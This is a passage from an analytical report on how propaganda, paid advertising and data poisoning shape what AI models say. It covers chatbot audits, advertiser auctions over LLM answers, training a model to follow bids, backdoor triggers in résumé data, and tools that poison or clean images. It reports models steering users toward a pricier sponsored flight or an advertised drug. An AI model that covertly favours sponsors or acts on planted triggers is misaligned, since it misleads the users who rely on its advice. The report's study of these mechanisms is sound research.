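The largest audit so far supports the more reassuring view. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, used a system to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, then put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news sources far more often.

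The Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk, deliberately chose harder questions for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

Chatbots sometimes repeated a claim without endorsing it. One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Claude replied that Russia's defence ministry had announced the capture, but that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counts this answer as repeating the claim. Under NewsGuard's rules, it might well count as misinformation, since it repeats the claim with only a caveat, while Alyukov and colleagues would probably not count it as support.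 Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

The rates fall to about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral if we count only the answers that presented the claim as true. These rates are still high, but the questions were chosen because reliable coverage was missing. Greene and Shapiro found that Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, whereas in GDI's test it flagged or contradicted only 60% of the claims it repeated. The two audits may have used different versions of Claude, but the different questions seem likelier to explain most of the gap.

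GDI also tested Claude with 191 suspect sites excluded from its search. Without the exclusion list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it for only one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of the 34). The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but it gives no sign that these sites were the reason Claude agreed. Other sites may carry the same claims, since Pravda and its sister sites mostly copy them from elsewhere.

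Two tests from the summer of 2026 fall between these extremes. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned propaganda outlet founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without naming their origin, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. NewsGuard took part in the second test with the US broadcaster NPR, using 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

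None of these audits separates what a model learned in training from what it found in a search. A benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language comes closer because it tested 60 models without web search, according to gentic.news. Its 75 questions covered 14 propaganda narratives in neutral, biased and manipulative wording. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model also scored the answers, although disinformation experts validated the scoring. Without search, a poor score must come from the model itself, but the cause could be either weak post-training or propaganda in the training corpus.

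### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for propaganda in training material. It found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helps crawlers by listing its pages in a sitemap.

Even if all 40,000 pages had been in a single crawl of 2 billion pages, they would have made up only one in 50,000. Filters and deduplication would remove some of them, especially exact copies. DFRLab still expects the rest to affect answers on Russian foreign policy, and more so in languages with less training text. It also cites the 250-document result, but that result was about making a model produce gibberish on cue, which is very different from changing its account of a war.

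To find out what a model had absorbed, the researchers used the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no post-training as an assistant. They gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text.

| Source | In Common Crawl | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| A January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
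| "Reliable Russian News", a site from Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Nothing |
| Pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms' sites | Empty pages | Nothing |
| Paid press releases on Glassbridge domains | Readable text | One release almost word for word, and some companies' contact details |

Common Crawl doesn't run JavaScript, so it misses the text on Glassbridge's own pages, but it can capture the paid press releases on the same domains, which load without JavaScript. One of these releases came from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and promoted a documentary about the Iraq War. Companies often send press releases to many sites at once, so the model may have learned this one from a copy elsewhere.

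The Doppelgänger result is also ambiguous, because Meta's filters may have removed the pages or the model may have trained on them without being able to reproduce them. Models are more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in their training data, which may be why an article with 17 copies left a clearer trace than thousands of separate pages. Even if a model can reproduce an RT article, an assistant built on that model would not necessarily endorse the article's claims.

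The audit shows that pages from the Pravda network are available to developers, but not that any current model trained on them or changed its answers as a result. Llama 3.1's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles and before almost all of the 40,000 pages entered Common Crawl.

The network may also reach training data through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Editors who rely on the linked articles may carry their claims into Wikipedia's text, which developers value highly, though a link alone doesn't copy those claims.

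### Training on state media

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues used Chinese state media to test directly how propaganda in training data affects a model's answers. According to their demonstration page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, they continued the pretraining of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three kinds of text: state-scripted news, other articles from state-controlled media, and ordinary web pages. They then measured how often each version gave a more favourable answer than the original model, where 50% would mean no difference.

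The paper shows that state-controlled media in training data influence how models talk about politics, according to a summary on solomonmg, the website of one of its authors. Pravda could therefore plausibly have an effect too, but the amount matters. Extra training on state media alone is a much stronger treatment than a few thousand pages scattered through a corpus of trillions of tokens. State media also differ from Pravda in having large human audiences, and they may influence models without anyone planning it.

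A follow-up by the same author found that newer models complete phrases from state media much more reliably than the models in the paper did. The newer models may have trained on more state media, or they may be better at memorising text of every kind.

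## Paying for influence over answers and parameters

State propagandists have to publish their claims and wait for a model to find them, and so do companies that hire GEO agencies. A company can also pay whoever runs the assistant. If the makers of the Varnley kettle did that, their money could buy any of these:

- a labelled advertisement beside the answer, which leaves the answer alone
- a change in the answer, so that the assistant recommends the Varnley more often
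- a change in the parameters, so that the model has learned to serve advertisers

The companies whose big assistants carry advertising say they sell labelled advertisements. Research on selling influence over answers or parameters is mostly theory and simulation, though some of it comes from Google and Alibaba, whose revenue comes largely from advertising and online shopping.

Changing an answer is technically easy, because the company that runs an assistant can instruct the model to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which the operator gently encouraged 23 leading models to favour a sponsor. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. But an instruction doesn't settle which of several advertisers should win, how much the answer should change, or what anyone should pay. Economists usually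 settle such questions with an auction.

### Bidding for the next word

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction that runs once for every token. Each advertiser supplies a bid and its own language model, which writes the kind of text the advertiser wants. Each model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The auction averages them, weighting each model by its advertiser's share of the total bids, and draws a token from the result.

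Suppose the next token will be either "Varnley" or the name of an invented rival, "Brunholt". Varnley's model gives "Varnley" a probability of 0.9, and Brunholt's model gives it 0.1. If Varnley bids 3 and Brunholt bids 1, the combined probability of "Varnley" is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

The price follows the logic of a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. The random draw can be pictured as the software picking a number between 0 and 1 and printing "Varnley" if the number is below 0.70. If the number is 0.6, Varnley would still have won with any bid above 1.67, so it pays 1.67 instead of the 3 it bid. If the number is 0.05, "Varnley" would have appeared even without a bid, so Varnley pays nothing.

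The auction can also blend advertisers. In one of the paper's examples, a language model writes a single advertisement for flying with Maui Airlines and staying at Stingray Resort, both invented companies. As one advertiser's share of the bids grows, the text gradually shifts in its favour. Dütting and colleagues intended the auction for space that a website or chatbot sets aside for commercial content. If a company used it to write the chatbot's answer itself, every model the auction averaged would belong to an advertiser.

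Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, object that an advertiser can pay for most of a sentence, such as "for the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via", and then lose the next token to a competitor's name. Longer texts also cost more, even if the extra words are worth nothing to the advertiser.

They also object that advertisers can lie about their models. If Varnley claims that its model gives "Varnley" a probability of 1 instead of 0.9, the combined probability rises from 0.70 to 0.775. When the software picks 0.6, the price falls from 1.67 to 1.25, so Varnley gets a higher probability and pays less. Dütting and colleagues consider it impractical for an advertiser to steer a text by adjusting individual token probabilities. That seems right for a long passage, but much less so for the one token that names the brand.

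### Bidding on whole answers

Soumalias and colleagues' own auction, MOSAIC, avoids these problems by having advertisers value complete answers. It starts from a reference model, which answers as it would if nobody were paying. Each advertiser states what every possible answer is worth to it, and the probabilities change according to this rule:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(total advertiser value / t)

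The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The number t sets how strongly the platform protects the reference model.

Suppose answer A recommends the Varnley and answer B recommends the Brunholt. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. Brunholt is the only bidder, and it values B at 1 and A at 0. At t = 1, B's weight is 0.3 × e, or 0.82, and A's stays at 0.7, so B's new probability is 0.82 / 1.52 = 0.54. At t = 0.5, B's weight is 0.3 × e², or 2.22, and its probability is 0.76. At t = 10, its probability is only 0.32.

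The rule comes from a trade-off. It gives the highest possible value of

advertisers' expected total value − t × divergence from the reference model

where the divergence (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities have moved. RLHF commonly uses the same objective, with a reward model's score where MOSAIC has the advertisers' values.

A fixed t gives less protection against advertisers with more at stake. If Brunholt valued B at 2, B's probability would be 0.76 even at t = 1. In their experiments, Soumalias and colleagues set t to 1 and defined an advertiser's value for an answer as the logarithm of the ratio of its own model's probability for that answer to the reference model's. With a single advertiser, the reference model then cancels out of the formula, and the answers follow the advertiser's model.

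A platform can't list every possible answer, so MOSAIC generates a few candidates, has the advertisers value them, and picks one at random with probabilities that approximate the rule. The reference model seldom mentions a brand, so the candidates come from a version given short descriptions of the advertisers. Soumalias and colleagues tested this on 50 questions, each with two invented advertisers, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. With twenty candidates, MOSAIC came close to the ideal probabilities and used about five times as much computation as an ordinary answer.

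### Why truthful bids are best

MOSAIC charges each advertiser t times the divergence between the probabilities with and without its bid. The table shows what would happen to Brunholt at t = 1 if it claimed different values for answer B, which is really worth 1 to it.

| Claimed value | Probability of B | Expected payment | Expected value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
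| 1 (the truth) | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

Brunholt makes the most profit by reporting its true value. The auction chooses the probabilities that maximise the claimed value minus t times the divergence, and Brunholt's profit is its true value minus t times the same divergence. When the claim is true, the two quantities are identical, so the auction maximises Brunholt's profit. Any other claim makes the auction maximise a different quantity. Soumalias and colleagues prove that truthful bidding is best whatever the other advertisers do, even when the auction uses only a few candidates.

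### Who bears the cost

Truthful bidding protects the auction from manipulation by its bidders, but it doesn't protect anyone else. Varnley didn't bid in this example, and its chance of being recommended fell from 0.70 to 0.46. Soumalias and colleagues acknowledge that staying out can leave a company worse off.

If Varnley also bids and values answer A at 1, the two bids cancel and the probabilities return to 0.7 and 0.3. Varnley then pays 0.12 and Brunholt pays 0.09 for answers users would have got anyway. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that hidden instructions in web pages create, except that the platform collects the payments and so has no reason to stop it.

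Users don't bid, and MOSAIC represents them only through closeness to the reference model. If the Varnley is the better kettle, Brunholt's bid reduces a user's chance of good advice from 70% to 46%, and Brunholt's payment goes to the platform. MOSAIC's calculation would be the same whether the Brunholt kettle was nearly as good or leaked.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models*, add users' satisfaction to the total that the auction maximises. In their food court example, each restaurant has a "strength" that controls how hard an assistant promotes it. At low strength, the assistant names a Thai restaurant alongside a Sichuan one, but at high strength it calls the Thai restaurant the best choice and warns users that they will regret skipping it. Since pushy answers annoy people, the best setting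 may well be lower than the advertisers would like. But the auction relies on another language model to estimate users' satisfaction, and users can be satisfied with a poor recommendation if they never hear about a better restaurant.

Users also can't give a paid recommendation less weight if they don't recognise it as paid. In the user study for *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), participants were unsure whether a product mention came from the model's training data or from a sponsor, and some tried telling the chatbot to stop advertising. Newer methods make sponsorship harder to spot. *AdSteer* (2026) describes a system that places a sponsored digestive supplement inside a list of recommended remedies, whereas an earlier method added it in a separate promotional sentence. The paper presents this as an improvement because the product fits the answer more naturally.

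### Letting unpaid content compete

In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, Han and Dai (2026) put unpaid material into the auction itself. Their system builds an answer in segments, such as sentences or paragraphs, and chooses one source for each. The candidates are the advertisements and "organic" content such as a Wikipedia page. Each has a relevance score, and an advertiser must bid at least a reserve price to take part:

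reserve price = worth of the organic content / relevance of the advertisement

Suppose the organic content has a relevance of 0.6 and a worth of 0.6, a kettle advertisement has a relevance of 0.3, and a holiday advertisement has a relevance of 0.1. The reserve price is 2 for the kettle and 6 for the holiday. If both advertisers bid 4, only the kettle advertisement meets its reserve price. An exponential rule like MOSAIC's then divides the chances between the kettle advertisement and the organic content. With the equivalent of t set to 1, the kettle advertisement has a 49% chance of filling the segment, compared with 33% based on relevance alone.

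Han and Dai prove that truthful bidding is again the best strategy. In their experiments, the auctions earned more revenue per advertisement than the most similar earlier method and produced answers closer to those without advertising.

However, the platform chooses the formula that sets the organic content's worth based on its relevance, so it can lower the reserve price if it wants more revenue. The reserve price is also lowest where the organic content is least relevant. Advertisers could therefore get into answers for the least money on poorly covered subjects, where planting pages is also easiest. Closeness to the ad-free answer is also an imperfect test of quality, since replacing one kettle's name with another's barely changes the text.

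### Advertising reward in training

These auctions act on each answer as the model writes it, without changing the model's parameters. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Alibaba's shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, instead builds the auction into training.

Their model receives the user's question and profile along with 100 possible advertisements and the bid for each. It writes an answer that includes some of them. A second model learns from users' clicks to predict which advertisements people will click. Training then uses this score:

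score of an answer = sum of (bid × predicted chance of a click) − penalties

The penalties cover formatting errors and too many advertisements. The model writes five answers to each question. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, then makes the model more likely to produce the highest-scoring one. The researchers then collect new clicks and repeat the process. If Brunholt bids 60 and has a 50% chance of a click, naming it adds 30 points to an answer's score. If Varnley bids 20 and has a 90% chance, naming it adds only 18. Training would favour Brunholt even though users are more likely to click on Varnley.

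Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 12,000 questions and tested it on 3,000 others. Another language model simulated the users.

| Method | Revenue per question | Advertisements per answer | Clicks per advertisement shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 70 | 4.4 | 44% |
| MOSAIC | 107 | 3.3 | 55% |
| LLM-Auction | 171 | 2.4 | 76% |

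The trained model earned 60% more than MOSAIC with fewer advertisements. After three rounds of training, a higher bid reliably brought an advertiser more clicks, which it hadn't done before.

This differs from poisoning in what the model learns. The researchers drew new random bids in every round, so no brand consistently paid more than the others, and the model learned to follow bids in general, even for advertisements it had not seen in training. If Varnley stopped bidding, it would lose its advantage with the next answer, but the tendency to favour whoever pays would remain in the parameters. A company that trained with the same bids throughout might instead teach the model to prefer a sponsor even after its contract ended, though Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

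Zhao and colleagues' auction charges advertisers their full bid for each click, which is easy to compute but gives many of them a reason to bid less than a click is worth. Apart from the chance of a click, the score also doesn't measure whether the recommended product suits the user. Meta's experiment with training on heart reactions showed that a model can learn to attract reactions at the expense of helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding measures of credibility and trust to the score.

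### What a data licence buys

Data licences are also paid deals that can affect a model's parameters, but the developer usually pays the owner of the text. Google, for example, has licensed Reddit's posts since 2024. Such a deal can give a developer permission to train on the text, access to material behind a paywall or a block on crawlers, and a cleaner copy than a crawler could make. Some deals also let an assistant show extracts with links to the publisher.

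A licence to use text doesn't guarantee that the model will repeat it or reflect its views. A newspaper archive of a million articles, at 800 tokens each, would make up 0.008% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences with a similar share of the training data, but they did so by repeating the same few claims thousands of times. An archive covers every subject, and its articles often contradict each other. Its influence would probably be strongest on subjects that few other sources cover.

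Even so, licences affect which views a model learns from. The experiments with Chinese state media showed that training on a publisher's text can shift a model's political answers even if nobody paid for that result. A licence may also add a newspaper's reporting to a corpus that would otherwise contain only free alternatives, including state propaganda.

A licence for a forum also covers whatever marketers have posted there. If Varnley's staff praise the kettle on Reddit, Varnley may gain influence without paying, while Reddit collects the licence fee. A direct feed would also prevent their comments from being lost during crawling and extraction, though the developer might still filter them out. Paid press releases can get into training data too, as shown by the one that Llama 3.1 reproduced, but the money goes to a distributor and the AI developer may not know about it.

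### What the assistants sell

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. It had extended them to eight more countries by 11 August, including the United Kingdom, Brazil and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, may see ads. The company promises, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It labels ads as sponsored, keeps them visually separate, and does not allow them near subjects such as health and politics. OpenAI also says the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*.

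Advertisers bid against each other for the space below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a second-price auction weighted by relevance and recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. Advertisers can describe the kinds of conversation in which they would like to appear, so the conversation influences which advertisement is shown. OpenAI promises that advertisements will not influence the answers.

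Google places advertisements above, below and inside AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* says that an advertisement inside an overview has to match both the user's search and the content of the overview. That suggests Google chooses the advertisement to fit the answer, but unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't promise on that help page that the advertisement won't affect the answer. Advertisers can't opt out of appearing in overviews and don't get separate figures for how their advertisements perform there.

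Google's newer formats put advertisements closer to the advice. *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026), Google's May announcement, describes tests in AI Mode, the company's conversational search. An advertiser can appear as a "Highlighted Answer" in a list of AI Mode's recommendations, such as the best language apps for a trip. Google's Gemini model also writes an "independent AI explainer" about the product inside the advertisement. Both carry the label "Sponsored". MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) reports a paid listing among the unpaid recommendations in the middle of an AI Mode answer.

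A labelled entry on a list is somewhere between an advertisement beside the answer and a change in the answer. The unpaid entries may be exactly the ones Google would have shown anyway, but a user who asks for the five best kettles now gets a list that includes a paid entry. The explainer also describes the advertiser's product in Google's voice, and although Google calls it independent, it appears only because somebody paid.

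Microsoft states that ads in its Copilot assistant appear below the answer, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Copilot uses the whole conversation to choose the ads and introduces each with a sentence explaining how it relates to what the user asked. Anthropic's Claude had no ads as of May 2026. Google's Gemini app also had none in December 2025, when a Google vice-president wrote that there were "no current plans" to change that, according to PPC Land's *Why Google won't put ads in Gemini*.

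### Testing the promise

The published evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI keeps its promise. Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa audited ChatGPT's advertising with 91 simulated accounts. They found that lower-income users were more likely to see advertisements, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That finding doesn't show whether the advertisements change the answers. OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but users can trust an answer that a sponsor has influenced.

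The SEO company SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts and found advertisements on roughly a quarter of commercial searches in ChatGPT and slightly more in AI Mode, as Kitson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026) gives similar rates and adds that the answers did not cite 88% of the advertisers who paid to appear beside them. That figure should be much lower if payment reliably bought citations. Payment may still have helped the other 12% get cited, but only a comparison with similar companies that didn't advertise would show whether it did.

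OpenAI lets Free users turn off advertising in exchange for fewer daily messages, which makes a better test possible. An auditor could ask the same questions many times from accounts with and without advertising, and compare how often the answers recommend the advertisers. This would detect advertisements that affect answers directly but miss any influence through training, because both groups of accounts would presumably use models with the same parameters.

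The separation matters because an advertisement in a model's input can change its advice. Researchers from Harvard and Mount Sinai gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases and had them choose between four drugs. Placing a clearly labelled drug advertisement before the case raised the share of answers choosing the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%, as Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*. The advertisement described the drug but did not ask the model to recommend it.

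The French medical site's summary *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026) reports that the effect exceeded 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and ranged from 3 to 18 for OpenAI's, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. Only 30% of answers mentioned the advertisement, and it did not lead the models to recommend unsuitable treatments, so its influence would be hard to notice in any single answer. The researchers used models from February 2026 and put the advertisement directly into the prompt, which OpenAI says it does not do.

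Some advertisements already reach models through outside tools, which assistants can call using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting assistants to other companies' software. *Ads for Agents* (2026) identified 101,363 such connections and measured the advertisements in the results that the tools return. The model reads these results before it answers. If a shopping tool returns an advertisement for the Varnley along with its search results, an assistant could pass on paid influence even though the company that runs the assistant sold no advertising.

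Users can counter a model's instructions to favour a sponsor by adding a short request to their question. *Just Ask for a Table* tested such requests on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI. The most effective one cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of about 47 on average in the open-source models, and to zero in OpenAI's. But this only helps users who suspect the sponsorship or make a habit of adding the request.

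## Data owners who withhold or spoil their data

A newspaper or a large forum can sell AI developers a licence to its text. Most individual authors and artists have no such deal, though developers may train on their work anyway. These creators can ask crawler operators to stay away, but not all operators comply. Some creators have therefore begun to spoil their own data, in protest or to get better terms.

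*Nightshade* (2023), which introduced a tool for spoiling pictures as training data, argues that such tools can give owners bargaining power. A developer may face no penalty for ignoring opt-out requests. But if the pictures it took without permission damaged its model, respecting the requests or buying a licence could become the cheaper choice. On this reasoning, owners only need to make unlicensed data expensive to use, which they can do without ruining a model.

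### How large a group has to be

One person's work is usually too small a part of the training data to matter. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, asked how many people have to act together. In algorithmic collective action, a group agrees to change the data its members supply so that a firm's model learns something they want. The group anticipates how the firm will learn, whereas in strategic classification, which Hardt had also helped develop, individuals respond to a rule the firm has already chosen.

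Suppose a freelancing platform trains a model to tag résumés with skills. Members of the group add the same unusual formatting mark to their résumés and label them "web developer". If the model learns the connection, it will give that label to any later résumé that has the mark. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal. The technique is a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger.

The group's success, S, is the probability that the model gives the chosen label to a randomly selected résumé once the mark is added. The theory guarantees at least this much (a 2024 revision corrected the terms in ε):

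S ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)] × ξ

- α is the group's share of all contributors.
- ξ (xi) is the largest share of ordinary résumés that already contain the signal.
- Δ (delta) is the largest lead that any competing label has over the chosen one among ordinary résumés with the signal. It is at most 1.
- ε (epsilon) measures how far the model falls short of the best possible classifier for its data. It is 0 for a perfect one and must be below 0.5.

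Suppose a group makes up 1% of freelancers and its mark appears in 0.1% of other résumés. In the worst case for the group, Δ is 1. If the classifier is perfect, the middle bracket equals 1, and S is at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or 90.1%. This guarantee is high because the group's résumés outnumber the others that contain the mark by about ten to one. If ε is 0.1, the guarantee falls to 87.6%. If the classifier is perfect but the group is only 0.1% of freelancers, it falls to 0.1%, which is practically no guarantee.

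If the mark never occurs in ordinary data, ξ is 0 and the formula guarantees success for a group of any size. That fits the laboratory finding that 250 documents in a large corpus can plant a backdoor. But the theorem assumes the data distribution is known, whereas a real model needs enough examples to learn the connection.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory in more than 2,000 training runs of a small language model, using 25,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. The group succeeded consistently with fewer than 125 résumés when it changed both the text and the label. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset. Even then, the model listed the skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first.

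Recruiting members is a separate problem, because outsiders may benefit without doing any work. Suppose outsiders get half of S, while members get all of S minus 0.2 for the effort of joining. Joining is then worthwhile only if S exceeds 40%. In the example with the perfect classifier, a group of about 0.17% of freelancers is enough to guarantee that. Once the group is that large, everyone has a reason to join, but somebody has to persuade or pay the first members.

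### Rival groups and privacy protection

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) extends the résumé experiment to two groups, each with its own signal and target label. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives guarantees for any number of groups. If 1% of freelancers use a mark to mean "web developer" and another 0.6% use it to mean "database administrator", the second group cancels more than half of the first group's weight, but if both choose the same label, their weights add up. Battiloro and colleagues confirmed that their guarantees held for classifiers trained on synthetic and US census data.

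A firm can also unintentionally reduce a group's influence on a model by using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the model may depend on any one person's data. Developers enforce the limit by capping each example's effect on the parameters and adding random noise during training. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this loss of influence in theory and in experiments with neural-network classifiers. A larger group can make up for some of the loss.

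These experiments all involve models that choose labels, not chatbots that write text. The experiments with planted documents are closer to the chatbot case, but many of them also relied on a trigger. A trigger can be useful to job applicants, who can put it on their own résumés. A novelist who wants to be paid has little use for one, unless the threat of planting a backdoor helps in a negotiation.

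### Cloaked pictures

Visual artists got practical tools earlier than writers did. *Glaze* (2023) describes a program, free since March 2023, that slightly alters a picture so that an image generator trained on it doesn't learn the artist's style. Karla Ortiz's painting *Musa Victoriosa* was the first artwork released publicly with this protection. Nightshade goes further by altering pictures so that a model trained on them learns to connect a style or subject with something unrelated, and the images it makes for other people can get worse too.

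The Nightshade paper gives the hypothetical example of Disney applying the tool to its pictures of Cinderella while coordinating with other companies on "mermaid". It predicts that a small number of altered pictures would be enough, so the attack could work even if crawlers collected only some of them. It also argues that if developers filter out the altered pictures, artists still get what they asked for, because the developers are no longer training on those pictures.

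That answer fails if a developer can clean the pictures and use them anyway. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this. It learns from publicly available examples what the added changes look like, estimates the change in a new picture and subtracts it. The University of Cambridge reports that, in tests, the system identified pictures altered with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) had earlier tested Glaze at its highest setting, along with two similar tools, and concluded that such changes do not reliably protect artists.

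Artists are at a disadvantage because they have to publish first. Once a crawler has copied a picture, the artist can't improve the protection on that copy, while the developer can wait for a better way to remove it. The Glaze paper warned of this, and also that a model could still learn an artist's style from older, unprotected works. LightShed depends on examples of known protection techniques, so a new one might work against it for a while.

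### Crawler traps and Poison Fountain

A crawler trap is a set of generated pages that link to one another without end. A site owner adds a link that human visitors won't see or follow, and a crawler that follows it keeps downloading nonsense. Owners have a practical reason to set these traps, since AI crawlers can slow a site or knock it offline. If the owner also disallows the trap in robots.txt, it will catch only crawlers that ignore the file. Text from some traps has reached Common Crawl, but that doesn't show that a model learned anything harmful from it.

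Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, has a more ambitious aim. On the project's website, its members say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to humanity, according to Futurism. The project gives site owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to its deliberately faulty code. An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. The member also said that the experiments with 250 documents inspired the project, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*.

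Those experiments are weak support for the plan because they relied on a rare trigger. Poison Fountain's code has no trigger and has to compete with all the working code in the corpus. Most of Poison Fountain's code passes one public set of code filters, so it could reach a model. But developers also train models on programming tasks that a computer checks, which rewards working code. The project promises a "practically endless stream" of bad data, but Futurism's report gives no measurement of the data's effect on any model.

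### A false death on DuckDuckGo

The Reddit forum r/poison, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post invented stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that, after one coordinated effort, the search engine DuckDuckGo for a time showed users an AI summary stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary now appears to have been corrected.

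The headline overstates what happened, because the episode is evidence of retrieval poisoning, not of damage to a trained model. It was also a fairly easy case, since no reliable outlet would have reported a death that hadn't happened.

Affecting trained models is harder, because a developer can exclude a forum that openly announces its purpose. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that developers will put up with some poison on Reddit because they still gain grammar, vocabulary and jargon from its posts. Reddit has taken no action against the group, which it considers clearly satirical.

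### Refusing to share

Owners can also withhold their data, which requires no deception. How much this hurts a developer depends on whether it can find a substitute. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without the sites that had opted out of crawling by January 2025. Leaving those sites out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge. In specialised fields such as biomedical research, models trained without the major publishers' data did worse.

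Models may need withheld data less as they improve. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied what happens when developers hold data back to keep a model from learning a particular skill. A chess model with no explicit training in how to respond to check still ranked the legal responses almost as well as a model that had that training. When the researchers later supplied the missing data, models learned the skill from a small fraction of the data an untrained model would have needed, and the fraction shrank as the models progressed. Owners of material that teaches a general skill therefore seem likely to lose leverage over time. Owners of new facts should keep more of it, because a model can't work out the result of yesterday's council vote from other text.

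Owners also compete with each other. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, model a platform whose AI writes content from whatever its creators agree to share. The AI then competes with them for users' attention. In return, the platform pays a fraction ρ (rho) of the AI's revenue to those who share, in proportion to what they contribute. A creator's income before costs, as a share of all the revenue from users' attention, is

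x / (X + A) + ρ × [A / (X + A)] × (the creator's part of the shared content)

Here x is the quality of the creator's own content, X is the total for all creators, and A is the quality of the AI's content. A equals the total quality of the shared content multiplied by a number that measures how well the AI uses it.

Suppose 20 equally good kettle reviewers publish on the platform, the AI's multiplier is 0.5, and the platform pays out 6% of the AI's revenue. If we hold quality fixed, each reviewer faces these choices:

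| What the other 19 do | Income from withholding | Income from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| All withhold | 5.00% | 5.02% |
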